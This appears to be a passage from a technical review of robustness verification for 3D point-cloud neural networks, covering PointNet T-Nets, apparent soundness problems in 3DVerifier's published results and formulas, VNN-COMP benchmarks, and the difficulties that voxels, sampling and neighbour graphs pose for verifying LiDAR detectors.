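The network with a T-Net is 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the other 13-layer network, although it has fewer parameters. Qi and colleagues measured a much smaller gain of 2.1 points from both T-Nets in the original PointNet.

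The benefit also appears smaller in the networks used for certification. On 64 points with max pooling, a T-Net raised accuracy from 73.55 to 74.63 percent in a five-layer network and from 81.22 to 81.91 percent in a nine-layer one. On 512 points, it raised the nine-layer network's accuracy from 82.12 to 84.61 percent. Lorenz and colleagues reached 85.7 percent on 64 points without a T-Net, so omitting T-Nets probably lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points if the rest of the network is large enough.

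The "full PointNet" in the accuracy comparison is also simpler than the original. Its layer list contains only one T-Net, placed before the first shared layer. The original has a second T-Net, which produces a 64-by-64 matrix. That T-Net's last layer alone has 256 × 4,096 weights, or about a million, which is more than all the parameters of the network tested here. The networks in the certification tests probably have the same design. If so, 3DVerifier has handled the nine products per point from the first matrix but not the additional 4,096 from the second.

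### Certified radii with a T-Net

The certification tests used 100 objects from ModelNet40. For comparison, Mu and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an object. The table shows some results for independent shifts of the points.

| Points | Pooling | Layers | Average certified radius | Smallest certified radius | Average attack | Time |
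|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Average | 5 | 0.341 | 0.021 | 0.727 | 0.12 s |
| 64 | Maximum | 5 | 0.554 | 0.029 | 0.791 | 0.43 s |
| 64 | Maximum | 9 | 0.541 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 4.26 s |
| 64 | Maximum | 13 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.218 | 24.42 s |
| 512 | Maximum | 9 | 0.109 | 0.0003 | 0.693 | 55.78 s |
| 1,024 | Maximum | 9 | 0.374 | 0.001 | 0.758 | 128.22 s |

The multiplication adds little to the running time. Verifying the nine-layer max-pooling network on 512 points took 55.8 seconds with a T-Net and 60.2 seconds without one. The times without T-Nets are for one round of the search for the largest provable epsilon. If the times with T-Nets are too, a ten-round search on 1,024 points takes about 21 minutes per cloud.

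The radii vary widely between clouds. For clouds of 1,024 points, the average radius is 374 times the smallest, so it is a poor measure of how robust the network is on any particular object.

Mu later extended the T-Net tests to 64-point clouds from two more datasets, ModelNet10 and Sydney Urban.

### Why the large radii are suspicious

The average certified radius for a five-layer max-pooling network on 64 points was 0.554 with a T-Net, about 40 times the 0.0137 without one. One would expect a T-Net to reduce the radius, because multiplying by its matrix adds slack that grows quickly with epsilon.

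The certified bounds for networks with a T-Net also seem too close to the attack results. For nine-layer max-pooling networks on 64 points, the average attack perturbation was 3.9 times the certified radius without a T-Net and only 1.6 times with one. The T-Net adds a relaxation, which should normally widen this gap.

The smallest radius in the five-layer max-pooling test was 0.029, so 3DVerifier certified every cloud at an epsilon of 0.01. At that epsilon, Lorenz and colleagues certified none of the objects for their naturally trained PointNets. The difference is striking, although their networks were larger and had no T-Nets.

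Geometry also gives reason to doubt certified radii as large as 0.55. Suppose a chair and a table both have this radius, and their points can be paired so that no coordinate differs by more than 1.1 within a pair. The cloud halfway between them would then lie in both certified sets, so the network would have to label it both a chair and a table. Such pairings should be easy to find for many objects if each cloud fits in a sphere of radius 1, and only one of the two objects could then have such a large radius.

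Larger clouds would avoid this problem, since doubling the size of every cloud also doubles the distances. But a change of scale should change certified radii and attack sizes by the same factor, which did not happen under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute coordinate changes). With 64 points, five layers and average pooling, adding a T-Net raised the certified ℓ1 radius from 0.0553 to 1.479, while the average attack size fell from 2.503 to 2.049.

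The networks with a T-Net may have been harder to fool. The average CW attack under independent shifts was also much larger than without a T-Net, and a second, gradient-based attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. But failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness, and they don't resolve the problem with the halfway clouds.

### A certified radius larger than an attack

The first row of the table contains a more direct contradiction. The smallest certified radius is 0.021, but the smallest successful attack on the same network used a shift of less than 0.02. A sound verifier could not have certified the attacked cloud at 0.021 or more, because its true limit must be below 0.02.

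Mu and colleagues say they used the same 100 objects in all experiments. The numbers could still be compatible if 3DVerifier did not finish on that cloud, or one number could be a misprint. The remaining possibility is that the verifier is unsound, perhaps because of the faulty pooling rule, which would apply to the maximum inside the T-Net.

The preprint and the journal version discuss these results in almost the same way. Neither mentions the contradiction or the unusually large radii, and both call the gap between certified radii and attacks reasonable.

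### A mistake in the product formula

The published formula for the multiplication contains another mistake that would make the bounds too tight. The mistake occurs when the verifier replaces a matrix entry with its linear bounds in terms of the input; the planes themselves are correct.

The upper plane contains the term l_x m. If l_x is negative, this term is largest when m is smallest, so the verifier must use the lower bound on m. That bound consists of a constant and coefficients for the input coordinates. In the published formula, the coefficients correctly come from the lower bound, but the constant comes from the upper bound. Mu repeats the formula.

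Let x lie between −0.21 and −0.19, and let m have the constant bounds 0.9 and 1.1. The upper plane is

xm ≤ 1.1x − 0.21m + 0.231

Replacing m with 0.9 gives the upper bound 1.1x + 0.042, which is at most −0.167. This bound is sound because the true maximum is −0.171. The published formula replaces m with 1.1 instead, which gives 1.1x, at most −0.209. That bound is false because x = −0.2 and m = 1 give a product of −0.2, which exceeds it.

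About half of the coordinates in a centred cloud are negative, so the mistake would affect many products. If the released program contains it, it could help explain the large radii. It may be only a misprint, though. In this example, the mistake raises the lower bound to −0.189, above the upper bound, and the developers would probably have noticed such results. The code is public, so one could test it by attacking each cloud within its certified radius.

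### Tighter bounds on products

3DVerifier always uses the same two of the four planes, but the others sometimes give tighter bounds. In the worked example, the unused upper plane for p₁s is 3.5p₁. It has the same maximum of 7 as the one used, but using it raises the lower bound on y₂ from −8 to −7.5. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also valid, so a verifier could choose the weights separately for each product to get the tightest bound on the class scores.

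A verifier could also split the range of each matrix entry. Halving all nine ranges of a 3-by-3 matrix creates 512 cases and halves the largest gap between the planes that bound each product. That is feasible for small networks, but a 64-by-64 matrix would need 2^4096 cases.

Research on transformers could provide further improvements. Lorenz and colleagues cite a 2021 transformer verifier by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues that also uses linear relaxation. A bound on a product is valid regardless of where the two factors come from, so better bounds on the products in attention layers could also be used for T-Nets. These bounds would not remove the imprecision that the T-Net's own ReLUs and global maximum add before the multiplication.

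## Network size and the comparison with image verification

Sarker and colleagues gave three reasons why verifiers could not handle point-cloud networks layer by layer: complex architecture, 3D convolution and the "dimension of hyper-parameter". They don't define the last phrase. Hyperparameters are normally settings chosen before training, such as the number of training rounds and the number and width of the layers. A verifier works on the finished network, so the number of training rounds doesn't affect it, but the number and width of the layers do, as does the number of points in the cloud.

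### Weights and neurons

The phrase may refer to the network's parameters, most of which are trained weights. A weight has the same value for every permitted input, so a verifier treats it as a constant. The verifier has to compute bounds for the neuron outputs, and in PointNet the number of outputs has little to do with the number of weights.

One of the networks that Mu and colleagues trained to measure the benefit of a T-Net has 443,656 parameters and no T-Net. Its four shared layers, of width 32, 32, 64 and 512, contain about 9 percent of the parameters, but they run once for every point and produce 640 outputs each time. The layers after the pooling contain the rest and run once. A verifier has to bound 40,960 outputs from the shared layers with 64 points and 655,360 with 1,024 points, although the number of parameters stays the same.

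In the original PointNet, the shared layers have about 1.4 million ReLUs for 1,024 points, while the layers after pooling have only 768. Each of the two T-Nets adds 1,216 ReLUs per point, which brings the total to about 3.9 million.

PointNet is large for a verifier, but some image networks are much larger. A typical small image network used to test verifiers has seven layers of 250 neurons and about 575,000 parameters. PointNet without T-Nets has 800,000 parameters but almost 800 times as many ReLUs as that small network. The image network VGG16 has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs, ten times as many as PointNet.

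### Memory for the bounds

A linear bound on a neuron has a constant and one coefficient for each input coordinate. For PointNet's last shared layer and 1,024 points, a full matrix of these coefficients has 3.2 billion numbers and takes up 12.9 GB, the same as a star set's generators. The verifier needs two such matrices, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. The GPU that Sarker and colleagues used had 12 GB of memory.

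Without T-Nets, almost all of these coefficients are zero, because a point's features before pooling depend only on its own three coordinates. A verifier can therefore store three coefficients per output instead of 3,072, which reduces the matrix to 12.6 MB.

Backward substitution needs a similar memory saving at the intermediate layers. It first goes from the last shared layer to the one before it, which has 128 features per point. A full coefficient matrix between these two layers would take up 550 GB, but storing each point's coefficients separately reduces this to about 0.5 GB. The verifier can also process the outputs in batches, which saves memory but not computation.

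Image convolutions allow a similar saving because each output depends on only a small patch of the image. But the patch grows with every layer, while PointNet's filters always cover a single point.

Global max pooling ends the separation between points, since any point could supply the largest value of a feature. The next layer combines 1,024 pooled features that may come from many different points, so its outputs can depend on all 3,072 coordinates. But that layer has only 512 outputs, so a full matrix relating them to the coordinates takes up 6.3 MB.

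A T-Net is worse because it makes every point's coordinates depend on the whole cloud before the shared layers begin. The coefficient matrix for the last shared layer then grows back to 12.9 GB.

A verifier could avoid this by treating the nine entries of the first T-Net's matrix as additional inputs while it bounds the shared layers. Each output would then need 12 coefficients, and the coefficients for all outputs would take about 50 MB. But the bounds would be looser because they would no longer account for how the matrix changes with the points.

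The memory required also depends on which changes the proof covers. For a rotation about one axis, the angle is the only variable, so each output needs a single coefficient and the final matrix takes up 4.2 MB, even with T-Nets.

### Running times without T-Nets

Mu and colleagues report that DeepPoly's relaxation, designed for images, can run out of memory on point clouds. They compared 3DVerifier with 3DCertify on networks without T-Nets, using a computer with 512 GB of memory. The table shows the average time for one round of the search for the largest provable epsilon when the points shift independently.

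| Points | Pooling | Layers | 3DVerifier | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Maximum | 5 | 0.40 s | 0.54 s |
| 64 | Maximum | 9 | 8.33 s | 51.43 s |
| 64 | Average | 9 | 8.87 s | 92.08 s |
| 512 | Maximum | 5 | 7.65 s | 18.52 s |
| 512 | Maximum | 9 | 58.31 s | 487.21 s |
| 1,024 | Maximum | 5 | 14.37 s | 21.01 s |
| 1,024 | Average | 5 | 50.05 s | 472.15 s |

3DCertify could not finish the 100-cloud test for the nine-layer network on 512 points or the average-pooling network on 1,024 points. It stopped after several clouds, so the times for these two networks come from only ten clouds each. If every round takes equally long, a ten-round search on the 512-point network takes about 81 minutes per cloud with 3DCertify and 10 minutes with 3DVerifier.

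The abstract describes 3DVerifier as orders of magnitude faster on large networks. The largest speedup in the table is about tenfold, and for five-layer networks with max pooling the speedup is between 1.4 and 2.4 times. The doubtful pooling rule in 3DVerifier probably has little effect on these times, because a correct rule would need no more computation.

On 1,024 points, 3DCertify took 21 seconds with max pooling but 472 seconds with average pooling, so the number of points alone does not explain why it stopped. A linear bound on a maximum usually involves only a few of the points, whereas an average involves all of them. Backward substitution therefore has to handle many more nonzero coefficients with average pooling, which may explain most of the difference in time. Average pooling is still easier to bound precisely.

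Verification time also increases with network depth. On 64 points with max pooling, going from five to nine layers made 3DVerifier about 21 times slower. By comparison, going from 64 to 1,024 points with five layers made it 36 times slower. The verifier substitutes backwards from every layer through all the layers before it, so each additional layer adds more time than the last.

### How far behind point-cloud verification is

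The first verifiers for image networks are only a few years older than the first one for point clouds, 3DCertify, which appeared in 2021. Mu and colleagues trace exact verification of image networks to 2017 and faster methods based on bounds to 2018. PointNet had been public since 2016, so researchers could have tried to verify it from the start.

The individual techniques moved to point clouds more quickly. DeepPoly appeared in 2019, and 3DCertify applied it to point clouds in 2021. 3DVerifier adapted the CNN-Cert framework, also from 2019, in 2022. By then, the best image verifiers had started to combine linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, which neither point-cloud tool does.

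### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with the same linear bounds. If they are too loose for a proof, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and considers separately the cases where its input is at least zero and at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer adds any slack. The verifier then recomputes the bounds, drops every case it can prove and splits the rest again.

The small network whose correct class leads by 3.2 − s can serve as an example. Its linear bound only guaranteed s ≤ 3.5, so the proof failed. The two ReLUs in s have the inputs a = p₁ + p₂ and b = p₂ − p₁. Splitting on the second one gives these cases:

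- If b is at most 0, its ReLU outputs 0. The upper line for the first ReLU then gives s ≤ 0.75a + 0.75, which is at most 3.
- If b is at least 0, its ReLU outputs b. The bound becomes s ≤ −0.25p₁ + 1.75p₂ + 0.75, which is at most 2.5.

The lead is at least 0.2 in both cases, so one split is enough to prove robustness.

With n undecided ReLUs there are still up to 2^n cases, but proving one case also proves every case it could be split into. Given enough time and memory, the method is complete for ReLU networks.

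GPUs help because computing linear bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN also improves the bounds themselves. It can use any slope between 0 and 1 for the lower line of a ReLU, instead of choosing between 0 and z, and it adjusts the slopes to get the tightest final result.

Splitting verification into cases would be slow for PointNet at present speeds. 3DVerifier runs on an ordinary processor and takes about 14 seconds per round for a five-layer network on 1,024 points, so checking 1,000 cases one after another would take about four hours. The global maximum is also harder to split than a ReLU, because any of hundreds of points might have the largest value.

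### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, a competition held yearly since 2020, compares verifiers on the same networks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

The competition grew in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An instance is a network with a property to prove and a time limit, and a tool solves it by finding either a proof or a valid counterexample. These are the results for some of the tools:

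| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without branch and bound. Its method is close to those 3DCertify and 3DVerifier use for point clouds. It found about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, but this gap probably exaggerates the benefit of the more advanced methods, because several benchmarks exclude instances that simple linear bounds can prove.

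The high shares at the top don't mean that image verification is nearly solved. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, which uses tiny networks that classify sentences. The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Type of input | Parameters | Input values | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft positions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
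| CIFAR100 | Images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 input values, the same number as a CIFAR image. PointNet without T-Nets has fewer parameters than the CIFAR100 networks. In input size and parameter count, it would fit easily into the competition.

The sets of permitted inputs vary as well. Most of the image benchmarks let every pixel change by a small amount. For VGG16, the sets range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Even a very large network can be manageable to verify when the set is small, so network size alone is a poor predictor of how hard an instance is.

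### No point clouds among the benchmarks

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a point-cloud network. A few others have no description yet, but their names suggest other subjects, such as cruise control and avoiding aircraft collisions.

MetaRoom comes closest, with networks that recognise objects in images rendered from a dense point cloud of a room. The proofs cover very small camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis. The networks take ordinary images of 32 by 56 pixels as input, so the benchmark does not involve unordered points or a maximum over the whole cloud.

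The competition includes most of the operations that have caused trouble with PointNet. Some of the networks in the NN4Sys benchmark, which covers databases and video streaming, contain 1D convolutions. Two small vision transformers multiply pairs of computed values, as a T-Net does. α,β-CROWN ran on all the benchmarks, and its developers say that it also supports max pooling. It could therefore probably load a PointNet, perhaps with some changes to the file. It is unclear whether it could prove anything for 1,024 points within the time limit.

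Adding the missing parts to a verifier may also be getting easier. In two months, two researchers used the AI programming tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second in 2026.

Point-cloud verifiers also lack the checks that the competition provides. When two tools disagree about an instance, the organisers test the counterexample. In 2026 they recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A similar comparison for PointNet could show whether the mistakes in 3DVerifier's published formulas are also in its code.

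### Image verifiers also fail

Fairly small image networks are still hard to verify, even when they were trained for verification. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from a larger test of six such networks. The test ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the six networks.

| Images | Network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Correct and certified | Timed out |
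|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the second row, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN certified fewer images for it and ran out of time more than twice as often. If all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network's certified share would be 74.6 percent, so it may be the more robust of the two.

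PointNet compares well with these image networks when it has similar training. For shifts of up to 0.01, the provably trained max-pooling networks of Lorenz and colleagues gave correct and certified answers for about 71 percent of all objects when each had 64 points, and 67 percent when each had 256. Coordinates range from −1 to 1, so a shift of 0.01 is 0.5 percent of the range, which lies between 1/255 (0.4 percent) and 2/255 (0.8 percent) of the brightness range for images. At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network reached 66 percent using branch and bound, which 3DCertify doesn't use.

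This comparison is rough, since recognising a computer model of a chair is a different task from recognising a photograph. It still suggests that point clouds are not necessarily harder to verify than small images. Comparing a naturally trained PointNet with an image network trained for verification would make the gap look much larger than it is.

Some image verifiers perform worse than α,β-CROWN. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3's approximate method on 30 properties from OVAL21, an older set of image benchmarks. The method proved none of the properties, found counterexamples to ten, ran out of time on six, and gave inconclusive results for the other 14.

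Researchers also simplify image networks before verifying them, much as Lorenz and colleagues removed the T-Nets from PointNet. The competition's version of YOLOv2, an object-detection network, has a much smaller main part than the original and reads images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The competition's vision transformers have just two or three layers, and their developers replaced one type of normalisation with another that is easier to verify.

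## Voxels, neighbour search and sampling in LiDAR networks

A PointNet proof covers a single object already separated from its surroundings, whereas a driverless car has to find the objects in a scan of the whole street. Zhou and Tuzel (2017) wrote in *VoxelNet* that a typical scan has about 100,000 points, roughly 100 times as many as PointNet usually takes, and considered PointNet's approach too demanding at that size.

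LiDAR networks therefore sort, sample or group the points before they apply layers like PointNet's, which creates a new problem for a verifier. PointNet's output changes only slightly when a point moves slightly, but when points are grouped into grid cells, even a tiny movement can put a point near the edge of one cell into another. A limited literature search up to October 2026 found no deterministic robustness proof (one without a probability of error) for a complete LiDAR detector, or for PointNet++ or DGCNN, two successors of PointNet.

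### Voxels and pillars

VoxelNet detects cars in a region that extends 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side, and is 4 metres high. It divides this region into 1.4 million voxels, each 40 centimetres high and 20 centimetres wide and deep. More than 90 percent of them are usually empty. In each occupied voxel, a small network similar to PointNet computes features for every point and takes the maximum of each feature across the points, which gives 128 numbers per voxel. 3D convolutions then combine neighbouring voxels, and the last layers predict boxes around cars.

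Each point enters the network as seven numbers: its three coordinates, the strength of the reflected laser pulse, and its three coordinate offsets from the mean position of the points in its voxel. As long as every point stays in its voxel, a verifier can treat these steps like PointNet, because the mean is linear in the coordinates and the remaining steps are linear layers, ReLUs and maxima.

The offsets jump when a point changes voxels. Suppose a 10-centimetre voxel contains two points, 2 and 9.9 centimetres from its left side. Their mean is at 5.95 centimetres, so the left point has an offset of −3.95 centimetres. If the right point moves 2 millimetres to the right, it leaves the voxel. The left point hasn't moved, but it is now alone, so its offset, which is one of its inputs, changes by almost 4 centimetres to zero. If the neighbouring voxel was empty, its features jump from zero to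 whatever a single point produces.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) replaced the voxels with vertical columns 16 centimetres wide and deep. These pillars need only 2D convolutions, which let the network process 62 scans per second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet. But the jumps remain, and PointPillars also uses each point's horizontal offset from the centre of its pillar, which changes from about +8 to −8 centimetres when the point crosses a boundary.

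VoxelNet's car detector keeps at most 35 points per cell, and PointPillars keeps at most 100. If a cell contains more, the network chooses a random sample, so two runs on the same scan can give different results. For a cell with 40 points, there are 658,008 possible samples of 35. A verifier could fix the random choice or remove the limit, but the proof would then apply to a slightly different network.

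### Points near a boundary

Lang and colleagues give 10 by 10 centimetres as an example of a common grid for LiDAR. If a point is 1 millimetre from the boundary of a 10-centimetre voxel and can move by up to 2 millimetres, a proof has to consider the voxels on both sides of the boundary. Near an edge there can be four possible voxels, and near a corner eight. If k points each have two possible voxels, there are up to 2^k assignments.

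The share of undecided points depends on the cell size and the largest shift. The table assumes that points are spread evenly within the cells and that every coordinate can change.

| Largest shift | 10 cm voxels | VoxelNet's voxels | PointPillars' pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 11.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 cm | 48.8% | 23.1% | 23.4% |
| 2 cm | 78.4% | 42.4% | 43.8% |

The PointNet tests with an epsilon of 0.01 use objects scaled to the unit sphere. For a car, which has a real radius of a little over 2 metres, that epsilon is comparable to a shift of 2 centimetres. In a grid of 10-centimetre voxels, a shift of that size means that most points could fall in more than one voxel.

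Exact verification is slow even when points can move only 2 millimetres. A car with 200 points would have about 23 undecided points in the 10-centimetre grid, which gives up to 8.4 million assignments. Checking them all at one second each would take 97 days, assuming only the points on that car can move.

A network can be hard to fool even when the jumps make its robustness difficult to prove. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that pillar-based detectors resisted attacks that shift points but were vulnerable to added points.

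### Listing the cases or enclosing them

A verifier can compute bounds that cover all assignments at once instead of checking each one. For example, one point could be in voxel A or voxel B. For some feature, the largest value among the other points is 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B. This point's value is 0.8 in either voxel, if we ignore the change in offsets.

- If the point is in A, the voxels have the values 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0.
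- If the point is in B, they have the values 0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 1.1.

A verifier that bounds each voxel separately gets 0.3 to 0.8 for A and 0.2 to 0.8 for B. If the next layer adds the two, the verifier computes a range of 0.5 to 1.6 for the sum. This range includes the impossible cases in which the point is in both voxels or in neither.

Linear bounds can preserve the dependence between the values of voxels A and B. Let t be 1 if the point is in A and 0 if it is in B, and allow every value in between. If A's value is 0.3 + 0.5t and B's is 0.8 − 0.6t, their sum is 1.1 − 0.1t, which lies between 1.0 and 1.1. This is a star set with one generator. It becomes less precise when several undecided points could be in the same voxel, because the voxel's maximum then depends on which of those points it contains.

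Branch and bound could combine the two approaches by splitting only on the points that matter most for the result.

Voxel boundaries are still worse than ReLUs in that they introduce discontinuities. A ReLU's two cases agree at zero, so the slack in its bounds disappears as epsilon shrinks. At a voxel boundary, a smaller epsilon leaves fewer points that could fall on either side, but each remaining one causes almost the same jump as before.

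### Sampling and ball queries

PointNet++, which Qi and colleagues published in 2017, chooses centres from the cloud instead of using a grid, groups the points around each centre, and applies a small PointNet to each group. The results form a smaller cloud, on which the network repeats the process. On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points, this raised accuracy from PointNet's 89.2 percent to 90.7 percent.

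Farthest-point sampling picks the centres one at a time, always taking the point farthest from those already chosen. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it as the sampling step of PointNet++. The method covers the object more evenly than random sampling, but when distances are nearly equal, a small change in the input can change which point it picks.

Suppose the first centre is at 0 on a line, and the two ends of the object are at −1.00 and 1.01. The next centre is the right end, which is farther away. If both ends move left by 0.01, they are at −1.01 and 1.00, and the next centre is the left end. Each choice depends on all earlier ones, so this swap can change which points the network chooses later. The swap makes no difference if the network chooses both ends anyway, since the order of the centres doesn't affect a later maximum. With 20 choices between two candidates each,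 there can be about a million sequences.

Enclosing these cases in a single range does not help much. If a centre could be at either end of an object, its possible positions span the whole object. PointNet++ subtracts the centre's position from every point in the group, so every input to the small PointNet would have a range just as wide.

The grouping step is easier to bound. A ball query selects all points within a fixed radius of a centre. If every coordinate can change by 0.01, the distance between a point and the centre can change by up to 0.035. With a radius of 0.2, any point between 0.165 and 0.235 from the centre could therefore end up inside or outside the ball. On a flat surface with evenly spaced points, there would be about 22 such points for a ball that normally contains 32.

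A verifier doesn't have to check all 2^22 combinations, because adding points can only raise a maximum. The maximum over the points that are certainly in the group is a lower bound, and the maximum over all points that could be in it is an upper bound. The PointNet++ software complicates this by limiting the group size, so a point that is certainly within the radius may still be left out once the group is full.

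Rotations avoid these problems because they leave all distances unchanged. Farthest-point sampling and ball queries therefore select the same points at every angle, apart from ties and rounding errors. A verifier could make the selection once and then carry bounds that are linear in the angle through PointNet++, much as 3DCertify does for PointNet. This would not work for VoxelNet, because its grid is fixed and points can move from one voxel to another as the object rotates.

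### Neighbour graphs in feature space

DGCNN connects each point to its k nearest neighbours. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, compute one value for each feature and each neighbour j of a point i:

eᵢⱼ = ReLU(θ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + φ · xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the features of the two points, and θ and φ are trained weights. The point's new feature is the maximum of these values over its neighbours. If the neighbours were fixed, a verifier would only need to handle linear layers, ReLUs and maxima over a few values. Wang and colleagues note that PointNet is a special case in which the value depends only on the point itself.

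DGCNN searches for neighbours again after every layer, comparing the new features instead of the original coordinates. Points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours because their features are similar, even though they are far apart.

This makes a verifier's uncertainty grow from layer to layer. Loose bounds on the features leave more neighbours undecided, which loosens the bounds on the next layer's features. If 15 of a point's 20 neighbours are certain and the other five could be any of ten candidates, that point alone has 252 possible neighbourhoods. If the bounds can no longer rule out any point as a neighbour, the verifier has to cover more than a million pairs in a cloud of 1,024 points, compared with 20,480 when the neighbours are known.

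Comparing the distances loosens the bounds further, because a distance between features involves squares of uncertain values. DGCNN also has a learned 3-by-3 matrix like PointNet's first T-Net.

It is also hard to determine how robust DGCNN is by attacking it. In *AdvPC* (2019), it was generally the hardest of four networks to fool. The suggested explanation is that changing neighbourhoods alter the direction in which a gradient-based attack should move the points. DGCNN may therefore be less robust than these failed attacks suggest.

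Point transformers use attention instead of such a maximum, and attention is hard to bound for the same reason as a T-Net. The literature search did not cover robustness proofs for point transformers.

### What GraphStar covers

A point cloud with connections between neighbours is a graph, so verifiers for graph neural networks might apply to it. These networks update each node using information from the nodes connected to it. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes GraphStar, a method for verifying them that is included in NNV3.

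GraphStar uses one star set for node features and another for edge features. Its main application is power grids, where nodes are connection points for generators and consumers, and edges are transmission lines. The power at a node and the electrical properties of a line can both be uncertain. Summing information from a node's neighbours is linear, so the method loses precision only at the ReLUs. Allowing the line properties to vary by 1 percent reduced the share of verified outputs by at most 0.2 percentage points.

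The graph's connections stay fixed, which is reasonable for a power grid because a measurement error doesn't change which places a line connects. In DGCNN, however, moving a point can create or remove edges. Uncertain edge features could describe how far apart two neighbours are, but not whether two points are neighbours. Tumlin and colleagues leave changes to the graph's structure for future work.

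They cite other methods, by Ladner, Liu, Hojny and their colleagues, that allow some changes to the connections. If such a method also supported DGCNN's layers, a verifier could treat every undecided neighbour as an edge that may or may not exist. The bounds would be sound but loose, because they would ignore that the distances determine the edges.

Graph size is another limit. The largest power grid has 118 nodes, and verification averaged up to 84 seconds per graph, even though the method analysed only the part of the grid within three connections of each node. Restricting the analysis this way would not help with DGCNN, because it can connect distant points and takes a maximum over the whole cloud at the end.

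The published description of GraphStar is also inconsistent. The robustness property lets every node's features change independently by up to epsilon. But in the set, all nodes share one coefficient for each type of feature, so the power at every node would rise or fall together. If the code works this way, its proofs cover far fewer changes than the property requires. For a point cloud with three coordinates per point, the set would contain only shifts of the entire cloud.

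### What to prove about a detector

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, direction and score, instead of a single label. Almost any change to the scan moves the boxes slightly, so requiring identical output would be too strict.

Even the number of boxes can change abruptly. Detectors often predict several boxes for the same car, and PointPillars removes the extra ones with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose overlap with it exceeds 0.5, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

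Two boxes of equal width are each 4 metres long, and one is shifted lengthwise by d metres. Their overlap is (4 − d)/(4 + d). The detector reports one car at a shift of 1.32 metres, where the overlap is 0.504, and two cars at 1.34 metres, where it is 0.498.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a property based on what a car needs to avoid a collision. The perception system must detect that an obstacle exists, cover enough of its width, and not overestimate its distance by more than a fixed margin. It doesn't need to identify the object's type or exact height. Underestimating the distance may make the car brake unnecessarily, but doesn't cause it to hit that obstacle. In the four fatal accidents the paper lists, the perception system missed or ignored something in the car's path.

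This property allows many harmless changes to the boxes, but it is still difficult to prove. Every permitted scan must produce at least one suitable box, which can differ between scans. A verifier could simplify the problem by proving that one particular box always remains suitable, but the proof would fail if that box became unsuitable for some scan, even if another box were suitable. The verifier would also have to show that non-maximum suppression never deletes the chosen box without leaving another suitable one.

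Bansal and colleagues considered detection networks not fully verifiable and analysed a conventional algorithm, Depth Clustering, instead. They sought a rule for identifying obstacles that the algorithm will always detect. In a simplified example, an obstacle at distance x has to be at least ax + b tall, where a and b depend on the scanner. Given the smallest obstacle that matters, engineers could work out the distance at which detection is certain, and then a safe speed. The algorithm could run alongside a neural network and detect obstacles that the network misses.

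### Training a detector with bounds

An earlier approach kept the neural network. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) modified PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that predicts boxes on a grid seen from above. For each 40-centimetre cell, PIXOR predicts the probability of a car and six numbers that describe its box.

Cheng defined a critical area of 30 by 30 metres in front of the vehicle. The training penalty there is zero if the detector correctly reports whether a car is present and each value describing its predicted box is within a fixed tolerance of the labelled value. Cheng used these tolerances to derive a margin for enlarging the predicted box, so that it is guaranteed to contain the labelled box when the penalty is zero.

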